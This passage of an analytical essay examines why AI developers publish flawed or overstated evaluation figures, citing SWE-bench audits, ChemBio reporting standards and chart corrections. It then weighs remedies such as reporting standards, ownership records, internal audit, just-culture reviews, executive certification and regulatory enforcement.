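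OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each problem. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had serious defects in their tests or descriptions. The tests for one problem required a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the instructions, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. The tests for another covered three separate faults, but the instructions described only one.

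OpenAI audited problems that a strong model found difficult, which are more likely to be defective, so the 59.4% does not apply to all 500 problems. The audit still shows that at least 82 of the 500, or 16.4%, were defective. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%. Developers were competing over small differences close to that level, as the best published score at the time was 80.9%.

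Models had also seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the instructions. Those problems account for 6.2 percentage points of the score, while the top score had risen by only 6 points in the previous six months.

There is no public evidence that developers knew the benchmark was faulty and kept using it out of fear. Anyone could have found the "get_annotation" problem by comparing the instructions with the tests, since both were public. But three expert reviewers per problem had missed the faults, and OpenAI needed a much larger effort to count them. For most of those 18 months, ignorance explains the developers' behaviour at least as well as convention does.

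OpenAI's decision also counts against the strongest version of the theory, since a major developer did stop reporting the benchmark first. OpenAI may have had less to lose by then, because progress on the benchmark had slowed. It also recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, which made it easier for others to follow. Anthropic still reported SWE-bench Verified scores for Claude Mythos and Opus 4.7, which it released after OpenAI's decision. This is better evidence of a convention because the audit was public by then, though Anthropic may simply have wanted customers to be able to compare the new models with older ones.

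In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the replacement, SWE-bench Pro, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of the 731 broken (27.4%), and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken.

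In eight months, the best models' score on this benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model could get at most 70% from sound ones, so at least 10 of the 80 points must have come from broken tasks. This was possible because some broken tasks had tests lenient enough to pass an incomplete repair. Others rejected correct repairs, so broken tasks could make a model look better or worse, and nobody could tell from the final score alone which effect was larger.

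Both benchmarks took their tasks from the history of real software projects, where developers had written the tests to check one particular change. Companies that moved from one to the other therefore kept much of the method that had caused the problems. OpenAI had said in February that SWE-bench Pro was imperfect, but the checks it described then were for leaked answers, not faulty tests. The episode suggests that agreeing to leave a flawed benchmark is not enough, because companies also need a sound one to replace it.

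### Where each kind of error is likely to turn up

These explanations would send an investigator to different places.

| Explanation | Where to look | Who is likely to find the error |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty absorption | The point where a summary replaced the evidence | Someone who can read both the summary and the original results |
| Normalisation of deviance | A series of recorded exceptions, each slightly larger than the last | A newcomer, or an outsider who still has the original standard in mind |
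| Structural secrecy | The boundary between the team that has the data and the people who review it | A reviewer who can rerun the test |
| Rewards and silence | What employees know but have not written down | An employee who is leaving, or an inquiry that protects witnesses |
| Shared convention | The benchmark or method that every company uses | An outside researcher, or a company with little to lose by leaving |

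The Columbia briefing fits uncertainty absorption well, because investigators could compare the engineers' slides with the spoken summary that left out the doubts. The developers' 2025 safety reports, which stated without explanation that a model was below a threshold, are only compatible with it. The people who made those judgements may have seen all the evidence, and the uncertainty may have been left out only in the public version.

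The Llama 4 case is consistent with employees staying silent about flawed reporting, because Yann LeCun criticised Meta's results only nine months after the launch, when he was leaving the company. But no colleague has said publicly that fear kept them quiet. Developers' wide use of SWE-bench Verified fits the idea that reporting follows convention, but there is not yet evidence that they used it for that reason.

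No public case from an AI developer clearly fits normalisation of deviance. To establish one, an investigator would need the company's internal reviews over months or years, like those Vaughan had from NASA. Developers disclosed many of the changes to test conditions on SWE-bench, and some were improvements, so these changes don't clearly show a gradual slide.

Some errors don't need these explanations, which mostly concern flaws that someone had seen or could easily have seen. METR's curve-fitting penalty lasted until March 2026 because nobody had noticed it, and METR corrected it openly. The wrong charts at the GPT-5 launch drew complaints the same day. When a flaw comes to light, a useful first question is whether anyone had already seen it.

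### The danger of hindsight

Once people know that a figure was false, the warnings that came before it look obvious. Vaughan told Times Higher Education (*Risk in the rules*) that hindsight would distort interviews about an accident as public as Challenger, so she began her research with years of documents that NASA had written at the time.

Studying only failures can make a warning sign look more reliable than it was. Suppose a company publishes 1,000 figures, of which 50 are false, and the logs show an unexplained exclusion for 40 of the false figures and 190 of the 950 sound ones. An investigator who reads only the logs for the false figures will find an exclusion in 80% of them and wonder how anyone missed it. But staff at the time would have seen 230 figures with an unexplained exclusion, and only 40 of those figures, or about 17%, would have been false. An unexplained exclusion is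 therefore a good reason to check a figure, but letting one through does not prove that someone was reckless.

The same caution applies to *Mastering Uncertainty*, whose 500 cases all ended in disaster. It omits organisations that suppressed similar warnings and had no accident, as well as those that discussed such warnings openly and had an accident anyway.

OpenAI says that flaws in evaluations have also become easier to detect, because capable models can now inspect tasks and tests at a scale that was impractical until recently. It would be unfair to judge the experts who reviewed SWE-bench problems in 2024 by what AI agents could find in 2026. A developer that published a SWE-bench Verified score in 2025 can reasonably say that nobody had yet shown how many of the benchmark's tests were faulty, but that defence doesn't cover a score published today without a caveat.

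## Remedies inside the organisation

The invented company could start by adding a column for the 40 excluded tasks to its results table. A reporting standard extends this fix to a whole industry by listing what every report must contain. Such standards address two causes of false figures: templates that make an omission look normal, and people leaving out doubts and details as they pass results up the company.

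### Reporting standards

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a detailed standard for benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, and they revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

| Group | Examples of what a report must give |
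|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger the test concerns, the scores that would count as evidence for or against it, and a sample question |
| Test construction and grading | The number of questions, how the evaluators chose them if they used only part of a test, and how they graded answers |
| Model elicitation | The version tested, the safeguards switched on, and the prompts and tools used to bring out the model's full ability |
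| Model performance | The average or best score, a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs |
| Baseline performance | The scores of human experts, or a reason for leaving them out |
| Interpretation of results | The evidence that would have changed the conclusion, the time staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements |

Most criteria have a minimum requirement, worth half a point, and a fuller one, worth a full point. For test size, the minimum is stating the number of questions the model faced. If the evaluators used only part of a longer test, a full point also requires stating the original length and how they chose the part. An analyst filling in that entry for the 85% figure would have had to explain the gap between 360 and 400 questions.

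All the information must be in one document, so a company gets no credit for a human score that appears only in the benchmark's original paper. A company may withhold details that could help an attacker, but it must show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's confirmation.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who helped create STREAM, compared the standard with reports from spring 2025, before it existed. They chose OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed available. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, and 8 of those were met fully by one or more. No report met the other 7 even partly. None printed a sample question from its benchmarks, described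 in full how the testers had brought out the model's abilities, or specified what evidence would have led the company to a different conclusion.

Individual tests met fewer of the criteria than these totals suggest. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one o3 test but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result for a single test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

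OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 had both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress, but the version of the test it used hid a real difference between the models. That version had one correct option per question. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran the harder version it recommends, in which a model must pick out every correct option, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached the limit of what it could measure. OpenAI stated which version it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report, so this was hardly a breach of good practice. But a reader who knew only that the test was "multiple choice" could not have known how much the scores depended on the version.

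The comparison has weaknesses. The three researchers applied their own standard, though they sent their judgements to the companies for comment and took any objections into account. They covered three reports from one season, and their impression is that reports have become more detailed over time.

Two other proposals cover what STREAM mostly leaves out. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, argue that readers also need to know who carried out an evaluation, how they were chosen and paid, what access they had to the model, and whether anyone reviewed their work. They scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 (nothing reported) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators had tested, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how evaluators were chosen and paid. 17 of the 20 reports scored zero on that last item. Average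 scores also varied within a single company, from 0.56 to 1.44 across four Google DeepMind documents.

*EvalCards*, proposed by Dhar and colleagues, deals more with what happens after publication. They reviewed 68 papers and identified three kinds of problem: missing details needed to repeat a test, results that are hard to find or understand, and a lack of evidence and procedures for holding anyone to account. To address the last, they propose that developers link each report to a form for disputing it, identify the team that must reply, publish deadlines for replies and decisions, and correct confirmed errors. The customer who got 76% from the invented company's model would then have known where to send the result and when to expect an answer. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that the format helps its readers.

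Evidence of adoption is discouraging. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, a separate project despite the similar name, write that developers have historically made little use of documentation they must fill in by hand. The project gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models into one database. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or maximum answer length. In 180 cases, both a developer and an outside evaluator had reported on the same model and benchmark. The outside evaluators' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none.

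These figures probably overstate how little the leading companies disclose. The database draws on leaderboards, test software and volunteers' contributions, so it may lack a setting that a developer printed only in a system card. Most of the thousands of models it covers also come from other developers. Still, comparing results across companies requires information in a form that someone can collect, and Reuel and colleagues show that it usually isn't available in that form. Their remedy is to fill in as much as possible automatically from existing records and show readers what is missing, without grading anyone.

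### When a complete report hides a weak argument

A company can fill in every entry on the form and still draw a conclusion that its evidence does not support. In the invented network test, the model broke in on 13 of 40 attempts. The company could report the number of attempts, the interval of 20 to 48%, the harness and the 40% threshold, and then call the model "safe". Readers may assume that the conclusion is sound because the form is complete.

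McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent empty compliance by replacing vague questions with specific ones, such as whether someone had independently reviewed the answer key. But they say the standard covers only the quality of reporting. A report can comply even if the evaluations or the risk judgement are badly flawed, as long as outside reviewers have enough information to discover the flaws. Under Staufer and colleagues' scoring, a report could earn full marks for review by disclosing that no review had taken place and explaining why.

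This is a reasonable limit, because people can't criticise an argument without knowing its premises. If the figures 13 and 40 are reported, any statistician can show that the result does not rule out a rate above the threshold. But someone has to do the calculation, and a company that treats the completed form as its final check may not assign anyone to do it.

Studies of surgery suggest that requiring people to complete a checklist may not be enough to improve results. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reported that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients after eight hospitals introduced a short checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared 101 hospitals before and after the province required them to use one. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference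 that chance could explain, although the hospitals reported very high compliance. The eight-hospital study had no control group, and the Ontario study covered only a few months on either side of the change, so neither study settles how well the checklist works. Together they suggest that a team's willingness to stop and talk matters more than recording that the checklist was completed.

### A record of who owns a figure

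When the board asked about the 85%, each of the ten contributors could point to a colleague. A company can make this harder by attaching a short record to every published figure, naming the person responsible for each part. This addresses the problem of many hands, because the board knows whom to question. It also removes the uncertainty behind the volunteer's dilemma, because the person assigned to a check knows that nobody else will do it.

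Suppose the invented company repeats its coding test properly. The engineer starts six runs of all 400 tasks and loses one to a network failure. In the other five, the model passes 306, 301, 309, 304 and 310 tasks, an average of 306, or 76.5%. A complete record might look like this, with names in place of the job titles:

| Field | Entry | Who answers for it | Candidate it makes answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
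| Checkpoint | Same version as the released model | Research lead, and the chief executive if she releases another | Executive |
| Harness | Version 3.2, one attempt and thirty minutes a task | Evaluation engineer | Software, through its maintainer |
| Summary script | Version 2.0, unfinished tasks count as failures | Engineer who maintains the script | Software, through its maintainer |
| Tasks | 400 of 400, with 38 to 43 unfinished in each run | Owner of the results template | Template, through its owner |
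| Trials | 5 complete runs | Owner of the results template | Template, through its owner |
| 95% interval | 73 to 80% | Owner of the results template | Template, through its owner |
| Runs discarded | 1, which stopped after 112 tasks with 84 passed (75%) | Evaluation engineer | Software, through its maintainer |
| Computed by | Analyst, from the logs | Analyst | Presenter, to her colleagues |
| Checked by | Evaluation lead, who recalculated the score in three hours | Evaluation lead, and the chief executive for the time he had | Executive |
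| Wording approved by | President: "Passes about 76% of tasks, not clearly different from the best rival" | President | Presenter, to the public |

The owner of the template is responsible for including a field for excluded tasks and explaining how to fill it in. If the analyst enters a false number there, she is at fault. The entry for the discarded run includes its partial score, so a reader can see that the engineer did not throw away a bad result. The interval is only slightly narrower than the 72 to 81% from a single run, because five runs of the same 400 tasks reduce the noise between runs but add no new tasks.

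The last two fields do the most to change people's behaviour. The time entry links the chief executive to the quality of the check. If it showed that the evaluation lead had one afternoon to check thirty benchmarks, she could not blame the lead without explaining the schedule she set. The president has to see the interval when he approves the sentence. His approval is a voluntary and much more limited version of the certificates that executives of listed companies must sign by law. If he then told journalists that his company has the best coding model in the world, he would be departing from wording he had approved himself.

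Software could fill in part of the record. *Rollout Cards* (2026), a proposed format for research on AI agents, has an entry for every rule that turns raw results into a reported number. Each entry gives the rule's name, version and settings, the data it used, and a list of what it dropped. A program can compile some of that list by logging which rows and fields the rule read. For the old summary script, the list would have contained 40 tasks. The accompanying software also checks that the files are complete and consistent, but an engineer still has to judge whether a rule suits the benchmark.

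Sign-off easily becomes a formality. If the evaluation lead has to sign for thirty figures in an afternoon, he will probably sign them all without recalculating any, and the company will have made him a moral crumple zone, the person blamed for errors he had little control over. Signing also does little by itself to make people honest. Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) reported in *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient* that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed at the top instead of the bottom. Later experiments did not reproduce the effect, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 after other researchers found signs of fabricated data in one of its studies.

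A manager can test whether a checker is doing the job properly by counting how many figures the checker rejects. If one figure in twenty is wrong, a checker who catches every error has about a 5% chance of approving 60 figures in a row (0.95⁶⁰). A longer run of approvals means either that the figures are unusually accurate or that nobody is checking them properly. The manager can find out which by adding a few known errors to the tables before they reach the checker, and then correct them before publication.

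Whoever checks a figure also needs the power to withhold it, and someone has to settle the dispute if the launch team objects. Without that power, the checker's signature shows only that they saw the figure. The company can decide separately whom to name publicly. It can keep the analyst's name in an internal record available to the board and put a senior employee's name on the published version, so that strangers angry about a chart do not target a junior employee.

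### How Anthropic corrected the Sonnet 5 chart

A record of ownership helps a company find the source of an error, but people who have already read the wrong figure need a correction. Fortune had to compare archived copies of OpenAI's Astra post to reconstruct the changes to it. A change log, a dated list of edits on the page, saves readers that work and makes it harder for a company to replace a figure quietly.

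Anthropic's launch post *Claude Sonnet 5*, published on 30 June 2026, includes an entry of the same date explaining why Anthropic replaced the chart for BrowseComp, an online search test. The original chart used a "simpler methodology" that underestimated the model. The entry also describes the new set-up, which comes from the system card. The model can use up to 10 million tokens (the small units of text that models process), earlier material is condensed when space runs short, and the model can call its tools from within programs. Anthropic also disclosed that it had changed the text around the chart.

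The correction changed the comparison readers cared about. The Decoder reported in a 1 July update to *Anthropic's new Claude Sonnet 5 closes the gap to Opus model series* (2026) that Anthropic had sent it a corrected chart, on which Sonnet 5 performed roughly as well as the more expensive Opus 4.8. The outlet left open whether Sonnet 5 was a better deal if it used more tokens for the same work.

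Schmalbach, a software developer, accepts that the new method may be better but objects to how Anthropic made the change. He points out that the cost axis used to end at about $10 and now runs to $50, so a model that had seemed to trail Opus 4.8 now seems able to catch up if the customer spends enough. He thinks Anthropic should have kept the old chart beside the new one, published the data for both, listed every difference in method and timestamped the correction, so that readers would not have to compare screenshots.

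A careful company should align its launch post with the system card, and Schmalbach goes too far when he describes the evidence as "tampered with", since Anthropic announced the change, dated it and gave a reason. But his list of what was missing is a good one. The log leaves out the old figures and text, how the simpler method got into the launch post, and whether Anthropic looked for the same problem in the neighbouring chart, which compares the same models on a test of computer use.

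For the invented company's 85%, a fuller notice might read:

> We corrected this post on 14 March. It gave our model's coding score as 85%. The correct score is 76.5%, below the best rival's 79%, and we withdraw our claim to lead. Our script left out 40 unfinished tasks, which the benchmark counts as failures. We have rechecked our other 29 scores and corrected two of them. The old and new charts and their data are below. We have written to every customer who received the old figure from our sales team. Questions can be sent to our head of evaluation, who will reply within ten working days.

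Withdrawing the claim matters more to most readers than correcting the number, because a customer may remember that the model was the best and forget the score. Other results need rechecking because a faulty script usually makes more than one figure wrong. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards* database lets readers report an error in its numbers, with a source, and keeps earlier versions after a correction.

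Change logs can also reveal bias in how staff check results. If errors were equally likely to make a company's models look better or worse, the chance that ten independent corrections would all improve the company's results is 1 in 1,024. A log with such a record would suggest that staff recheck mainly the disappointing results. But a log contains only the errors that someone has found and admitted, so a short log may mean that the company made few errors or that it never checked for them.

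### Three lines of defence

NASA's reviewers relied on the project engineers' own analysis, and an AI company's safety committee can likewise rely on its evaluation team's. The company can avoid this dependence by having other employees check the team's analysis and giving them access to the raw results. Staufer and colleagues accept an organisation's own experts as reviewers if they were not previously involved in the evaluation.

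Banks and other large companies often organise such checks in three lines of defence. The staff who do the work manage its risks day to day. Specialists in risk and compliance set rules and monitor whether staff follow them. Internal auditors examine whether both groups are doing their jobs, and report to the board of directors. Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, proposed in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023) that AI companies adopt this model. He argued that it could expose risks that nobody was covering and help boards oversee managers.

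In the invented company, the evaluation team and the communications department would remain responsible for getting the chart right. A risk team would decide how scripts must treat unfinished tasks and would recalculate some scores from the logs. The internal auditors would choose published figures at random, trace each back to its log and ask whether the risk team had noticed any errors. If 15 of the company's 300 published figures were false, a random sample of 30 would have about an 80% chance of including at least one. The auditors could therefore show the board that the checks were failing without finding every false figure.

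All three groups work for the same executives, so they provide much less protection than three independent checks would. The chief executive wants the launch to succeed, and all three groups fear her because she can influence the budget, promotions and future careers of anyone who might object to a chart.

Evaluation and risk teams largely answer to management. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, makes recommendations that the company's leadership can reject. Internal audit is supposed to be different because it answers to the board. Schuett develops this point in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024) and adds that auditors could also receive reports from whistleblowers. He acknowledges that senior managers can still influence auditors, that audits slow work down, and that they depend on people who can recognise bad practices. To protect the auditors, the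 board should appoint their head, set their budget and have the sole power to dismiss them. Even these measures give limited protection if the chief executive dominates the board. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg has long been both chief executive and chairman and held a majority of shareholder votes.

Experience in banking is another reason not to rely on the three lines model. After the financial crisis, the UK Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards (2013) concluded in *Changing Banking for Good* that the three lines had given banks a misplaced sense of security. Responsibilities were blurred, and the staff meant to challenge bankers lacked the status to do it. Adding a fourth group of checkers would not have solved that, for the same reason that a sixth reviewer of the same results table catches almost nothing. An AI company would do better to give one auditor the logs, enough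 computing power to rerun a test and a regular private meeting with the board.

### Blame-free review

None of these measures will get the analyst to say what she knows if she expects to lose her job for saying it. Many safety specialists therefore recommend reviews that aim to explain an error without punishing anyone.

Aviation provides some of the best evidence. In 2001 Denmark began to let air traffic controllers report their own mistakes confidentially and without punishment if they did so within 72 hours. According to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), the country's air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Controllers had been keeping quiet about their mistakes, and the service could now see problems it had missed. The figures do not show how many accidents this prevented.

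More reported errors can be a good sign. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), the management scholar Amy Edmondson found more detected drug errors in hospital units with better leadership. Her explanation was that nurses there were more willing to discuss mistakes. Similarly, the team that issues the most corrections at an AI company could be its most honest, and punishing that team for its corrections would be a mistake.

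Software companies adopted the idea for reviewing system failures. In *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), Google engineers describe the blameless postmortem, a written review whose authors assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. In such a review, the company would ask why the summary script's author thought its rule was right and how the script came to be used on another benchmark. The answers would help the company prevent the next error, whereas dismissing the author would not.

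The assumption of good faith fits the script's author but not the analyst, who had the information and did not act sensibly on it. Blanket immunity would also give her more reason to stay silent, because she could count on her bonus without risking a penalty. The Danish rule avoids this problem by protecting only people who come forward promptly.

The doctors Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost make a broader case for individual penalties in *Balancing "No Blame" with Accountability in Patient Safety* (2009). They argue that once a hospital has made it easy to follow proven precautions such as hand washing, it should punish staff who repeatedly ignore them. In their view, blaming the system for these lapses excuses people who chose not to comply. Customers who relied on the 85% could make a similar complaint about a company that explained its error at length but held nobody to account.

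Supporters of "just culture" try to preserve honest reporting without excusing everything. The psychologist James Reason set out the idea in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), and David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, turned it into rules for hospitals in *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (2001). Under Marx's approach, a manager supports someone who made an honest slip, coaches someone who drifted into a risky habit without recognising the danger, and disciplines someone who knowingly took an unjustifiable risk.

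The script's author made an honest mistake, so the company should fix the script and thank her for explaining it. The evaluation lead took a risky shortcut under pressure, so the company should change his workload as well as his habits. The analyst knew the figure was wrong and let it go out, which justifies discipline. Discipline is also justified for a chief executive who tells a subordinate to spare her the details when he starts to mention a problem with the count.

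Reason recommends a substitution test to separate these cases: would a colleague with the same training have done the same thing in the same situation? If so, blaming the individual makes little sense. This is compatible with Dennis Thompson's refusal to accept "anyone would have done it" as an excuse, as long as the test is used only for mistakes. If every engineer would have misjudged the script's rule, the rule was easy to misjudge. But analysts who knowingly pass on a false figure are at fault even if all their colleagues would have done the same, and so is a manager who taught them that this was acceptable.

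The line between an honest mistake and recklessness can also be abused. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, argues in *Just Culture* (2007) that who draws the line matters more than where it falls. An executive who draws it can classify an employee's mistake as reckless and her own impossible schedule as an honest mistake. To reduce that danger, the board could ask its internal auditors to establish the facts, with a promise of protection for anyone who comes forward. People outside the launch team's chain of command would then decide on discipline. The same procedure should apply to the chief executive, who should have no say in the outcome when her own decisions are part of the case.

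## Legal duties and outside checks

A chief executive who dominates her board can drop an internal procedure whenever it becomes inconvenient, but she cannot ignore questions from a court or a regulator. An executive who may have to explain a figure to an outsider has a reason to find out beforehand how her staff produced it. Lawmakers in the United States and Britain have tried to create this incentive in finance in two different ways.

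### Chief executives who certify their accounts

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify every annual and quarterly report. They state that they have reviewed the report and that, based on their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no omission that makes it misleading.

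If the same rule covered AI evaluations, the words "based on their knowledge" would protect the invented company's chief executive, who never saw the log. But the signing officers must also certify that they have designed internal controls to bring important information to them and have evaluated those controls within the previous 90 days. She would have struggled to certify that, because the company had no procedure for telling anyone above the analyst about the 40 missing tasks.

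The officers must also tell the company's auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls. Under Section 304, if a company has to restate its accounts because of misconduct, both officers must repay any bonus they received in the 12 months after the faulty report, along with any profit from selling company shares in that time. The section does not require the misconduct to be their own.

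Section 906 makes false certification a crime. Under the U.S. Code's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* (2021), an officer who knowingly certifies a non-compliant report faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. If the officer does so wilfully, the limits are 20 years and $5 million.

Researchers have found that the certificates had mixed effects. Yeager (2007), in *FSU researcher*, reports that Bruce Haslem and two colleagues found that investors learned nothing new from them. According to Haslem, investors had already worked out which companies had reliable accounts. The finding concerns share prices, and executives may still have taken more care over later reports.

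Mastrolia (2009), in *Has Sarbanes-Oxley improved quarterly financial reporting quality?*, measured unusual accounting adjustments, which managers can use to make profits look better or smoother. After Sarbanes-Oxley, reporting improved at companies that had used these adjustments most aggressively and got worse at those that had used them little. Some of this may be chance, because companies at either extreme in one period tend to be closer to the middle in the next.

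Prosecutors had trouble with the criminal provisions from the start. The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* describes the trial of Richard Scrushy, the founder of the healthcare company HealthSouth. Several of the company's finance executives had pleaded guilty, but the jury acquitted Scrushy of all charges, including false certification. The magazine CFO later reported that, according to a government task force, only three chief financial officers had been convicted of violating the Act directly.

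The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US listed companies, can act against false certificates without proving a crime, even when an officer was merely negligent. *Unflexed Muscle* (2025), by law professor Marc Steinberg and a co-author on CLS Blue Sky Blog, found no SEC case based solely on a negligent certificate and apparently only one based solely on a knowingly false one. From 2020 to 2024 the SEC brought fewer than two dozen actions that included a certification claim, compared with 784 enforcement actions of all types in the 2023 fiscal year alone. Most of the certification claims named officers of small companies.

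The certificates may have worked even though enforcement is rare, because officers who fear prison may check their accounts and leave the SEC with little to pursue. But executives at large companies have had less to fear than the law's text suggests.

Compliance may even protect executives. Pozner, Mohliver and Moore studied companies that had to correct their published accounts. They compared those bound by section 404 of the Act, which requires an assessment of internal controls, with similar companies that were exempt. After the law came in, the exempt companies became more likely to replace their chief executives following a correction, while the companies bound by section 404 became less likely to. One explanation is that a company that can point to certified controls feels less need to remove its chief executive to show that it takes the error seriously.

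### Named responsibilities in British banks

Britain started from the problem of many hands. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards found that top bankers had avoided accountability "by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". The Commission called the second excuse "the Murder on the Orient Express defence" (quoted in New Statesman, 2013), after the Agatha Christie novel in which all the suspects took part in the killing. The ten contributors to the invented 85% could use the same defence.

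The Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, requires every bank to divide its main responsibilities among named people before anything goes wrong. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes how it works. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing how these responsibilities fit together. Regulators approve the managers before they start. A manager must take reasonable steps to control her part of the business, including when she delegates the work. A second tier, the Certification Regime, requires the bank to certify each year that other staff in risky jobs are fit to do them.

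In surveys by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that run the regime, 94% of senior managers thought it had changed behaviour in the industry for the better, and about 70% of the regulator's own supervisors said it had helped them hold individuals to account. Reid objects in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the 120 or so firms surveyed were less than a tenth of those regulated. The sample size is a minor weakness, since a random sample of 120 would put a result of 95% within about 4 points of the true figure. The bigger problem is that a regulator asked the firms it supervises whether its own rules were working. The regulator acknowledged this and advised caution.

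It also cited a survey by the Banking Standards Board, an independent body. The share of bank staff who believed their leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. The survey had no comparison group, so other changes in banking could explain some of the rise.

Few managers have faced penalties. Herbert Smith Freehills' *Has The FCA Made Individual Responsibility In Banking A Reality?* (2022) gives figures from the Financial Conduct Authority, the other regulator. Of 24 closed investigations into senior managers, 20 ended without formal action and two led to a fine or public censure. IFA Magazine's *Just one senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR* reports a later count of 64 investigations and one enforcement action. The two counts probably use different definitions.

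A senior official at the Financial Conduct Authority argued that the main benefit was that firms had improved their controls so that senior managers could see more of what was happening beneath them. This is plausible. The Prudential Regulation Authority, for example, says its supervisors increasingly ask a bank to name the manager who will fix a particular problem.

The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) would keep named managers but aims to halve the regime's burden on firms. Several respondents to the government's consultation said that the annual certificate for less senior staff had become a formality, and ministers plan to remove it from primary legislation. A yearly certificate for every engineer who works on an evaluation harness would probably become a formality at AI companies too. A written statement making one executive responsible for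 all published evaluation results would take an hour to write, and the board would know whom to question.

### Two companies that overstated their accuracy

Authorities can act on a false performance claim without a special AI law. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts clinical notes for hospitals. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The attorney general said an investigation found that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals.

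If the advertised rate is per summary, a tester would have to examine about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. At the advertised rate, fewer than about 54 of the first 5.4 million would contain a severe error.

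Pieces's error rate depends heavily on what counts as "severe". The settlement therefore requires the company either to disclose clearly what its metrics mean or to have an outside auditor substantiate them, as Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains. Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate. According to Healthcare Dive, it also said the agreement was not a financial settlement.

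The second company, Workado, sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI had written a text. It claimed the tool was more than 98% accurate, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The National Law Review reports that independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US law against deceptive advertising, alleged that Workado had trained the tool to work well only on academic writing.

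The FTC announced a final order that bars Workado from advertising the accuracy of its detection products unless it has competent and reliable evidence. Workado must also email eligible customers about the settlement, so the correction reaches some of the people who relied on its accuracy claim.

The companies bore the consequences in both cases. Workado is the only respondent on the FTC's case page, and the Texas agreement binds Pieces. Neither authority publicly disclosed who calculated the figures, who approved the advertisements, or whether anyone inside the companies objected. The FTC can bring cases against executives who took part in a deception or had the power to stop it, but it did not do so in the Workado case.

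These remedies would help the hypothetical company's future customers more than its past ones. An order would stop it from advertising the 85% score and make it keep evidence for the next one. The board would still have to find out why the analyst kept quiet.

### What AI laws require of evaluation reports

Newer laws address the largest AI developers directly, but they mostly concern severe dangers. California's SB 53 applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. When one of these larger companies releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

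| Law | False or misleading statements it covers | Maximum penalty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it, and a large developer's statements about following its own safety framework | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | False statements in the safety reporting the Act requires | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | From January 2027 |
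| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information supplied in response to a request from the European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines possible since August 2026 |

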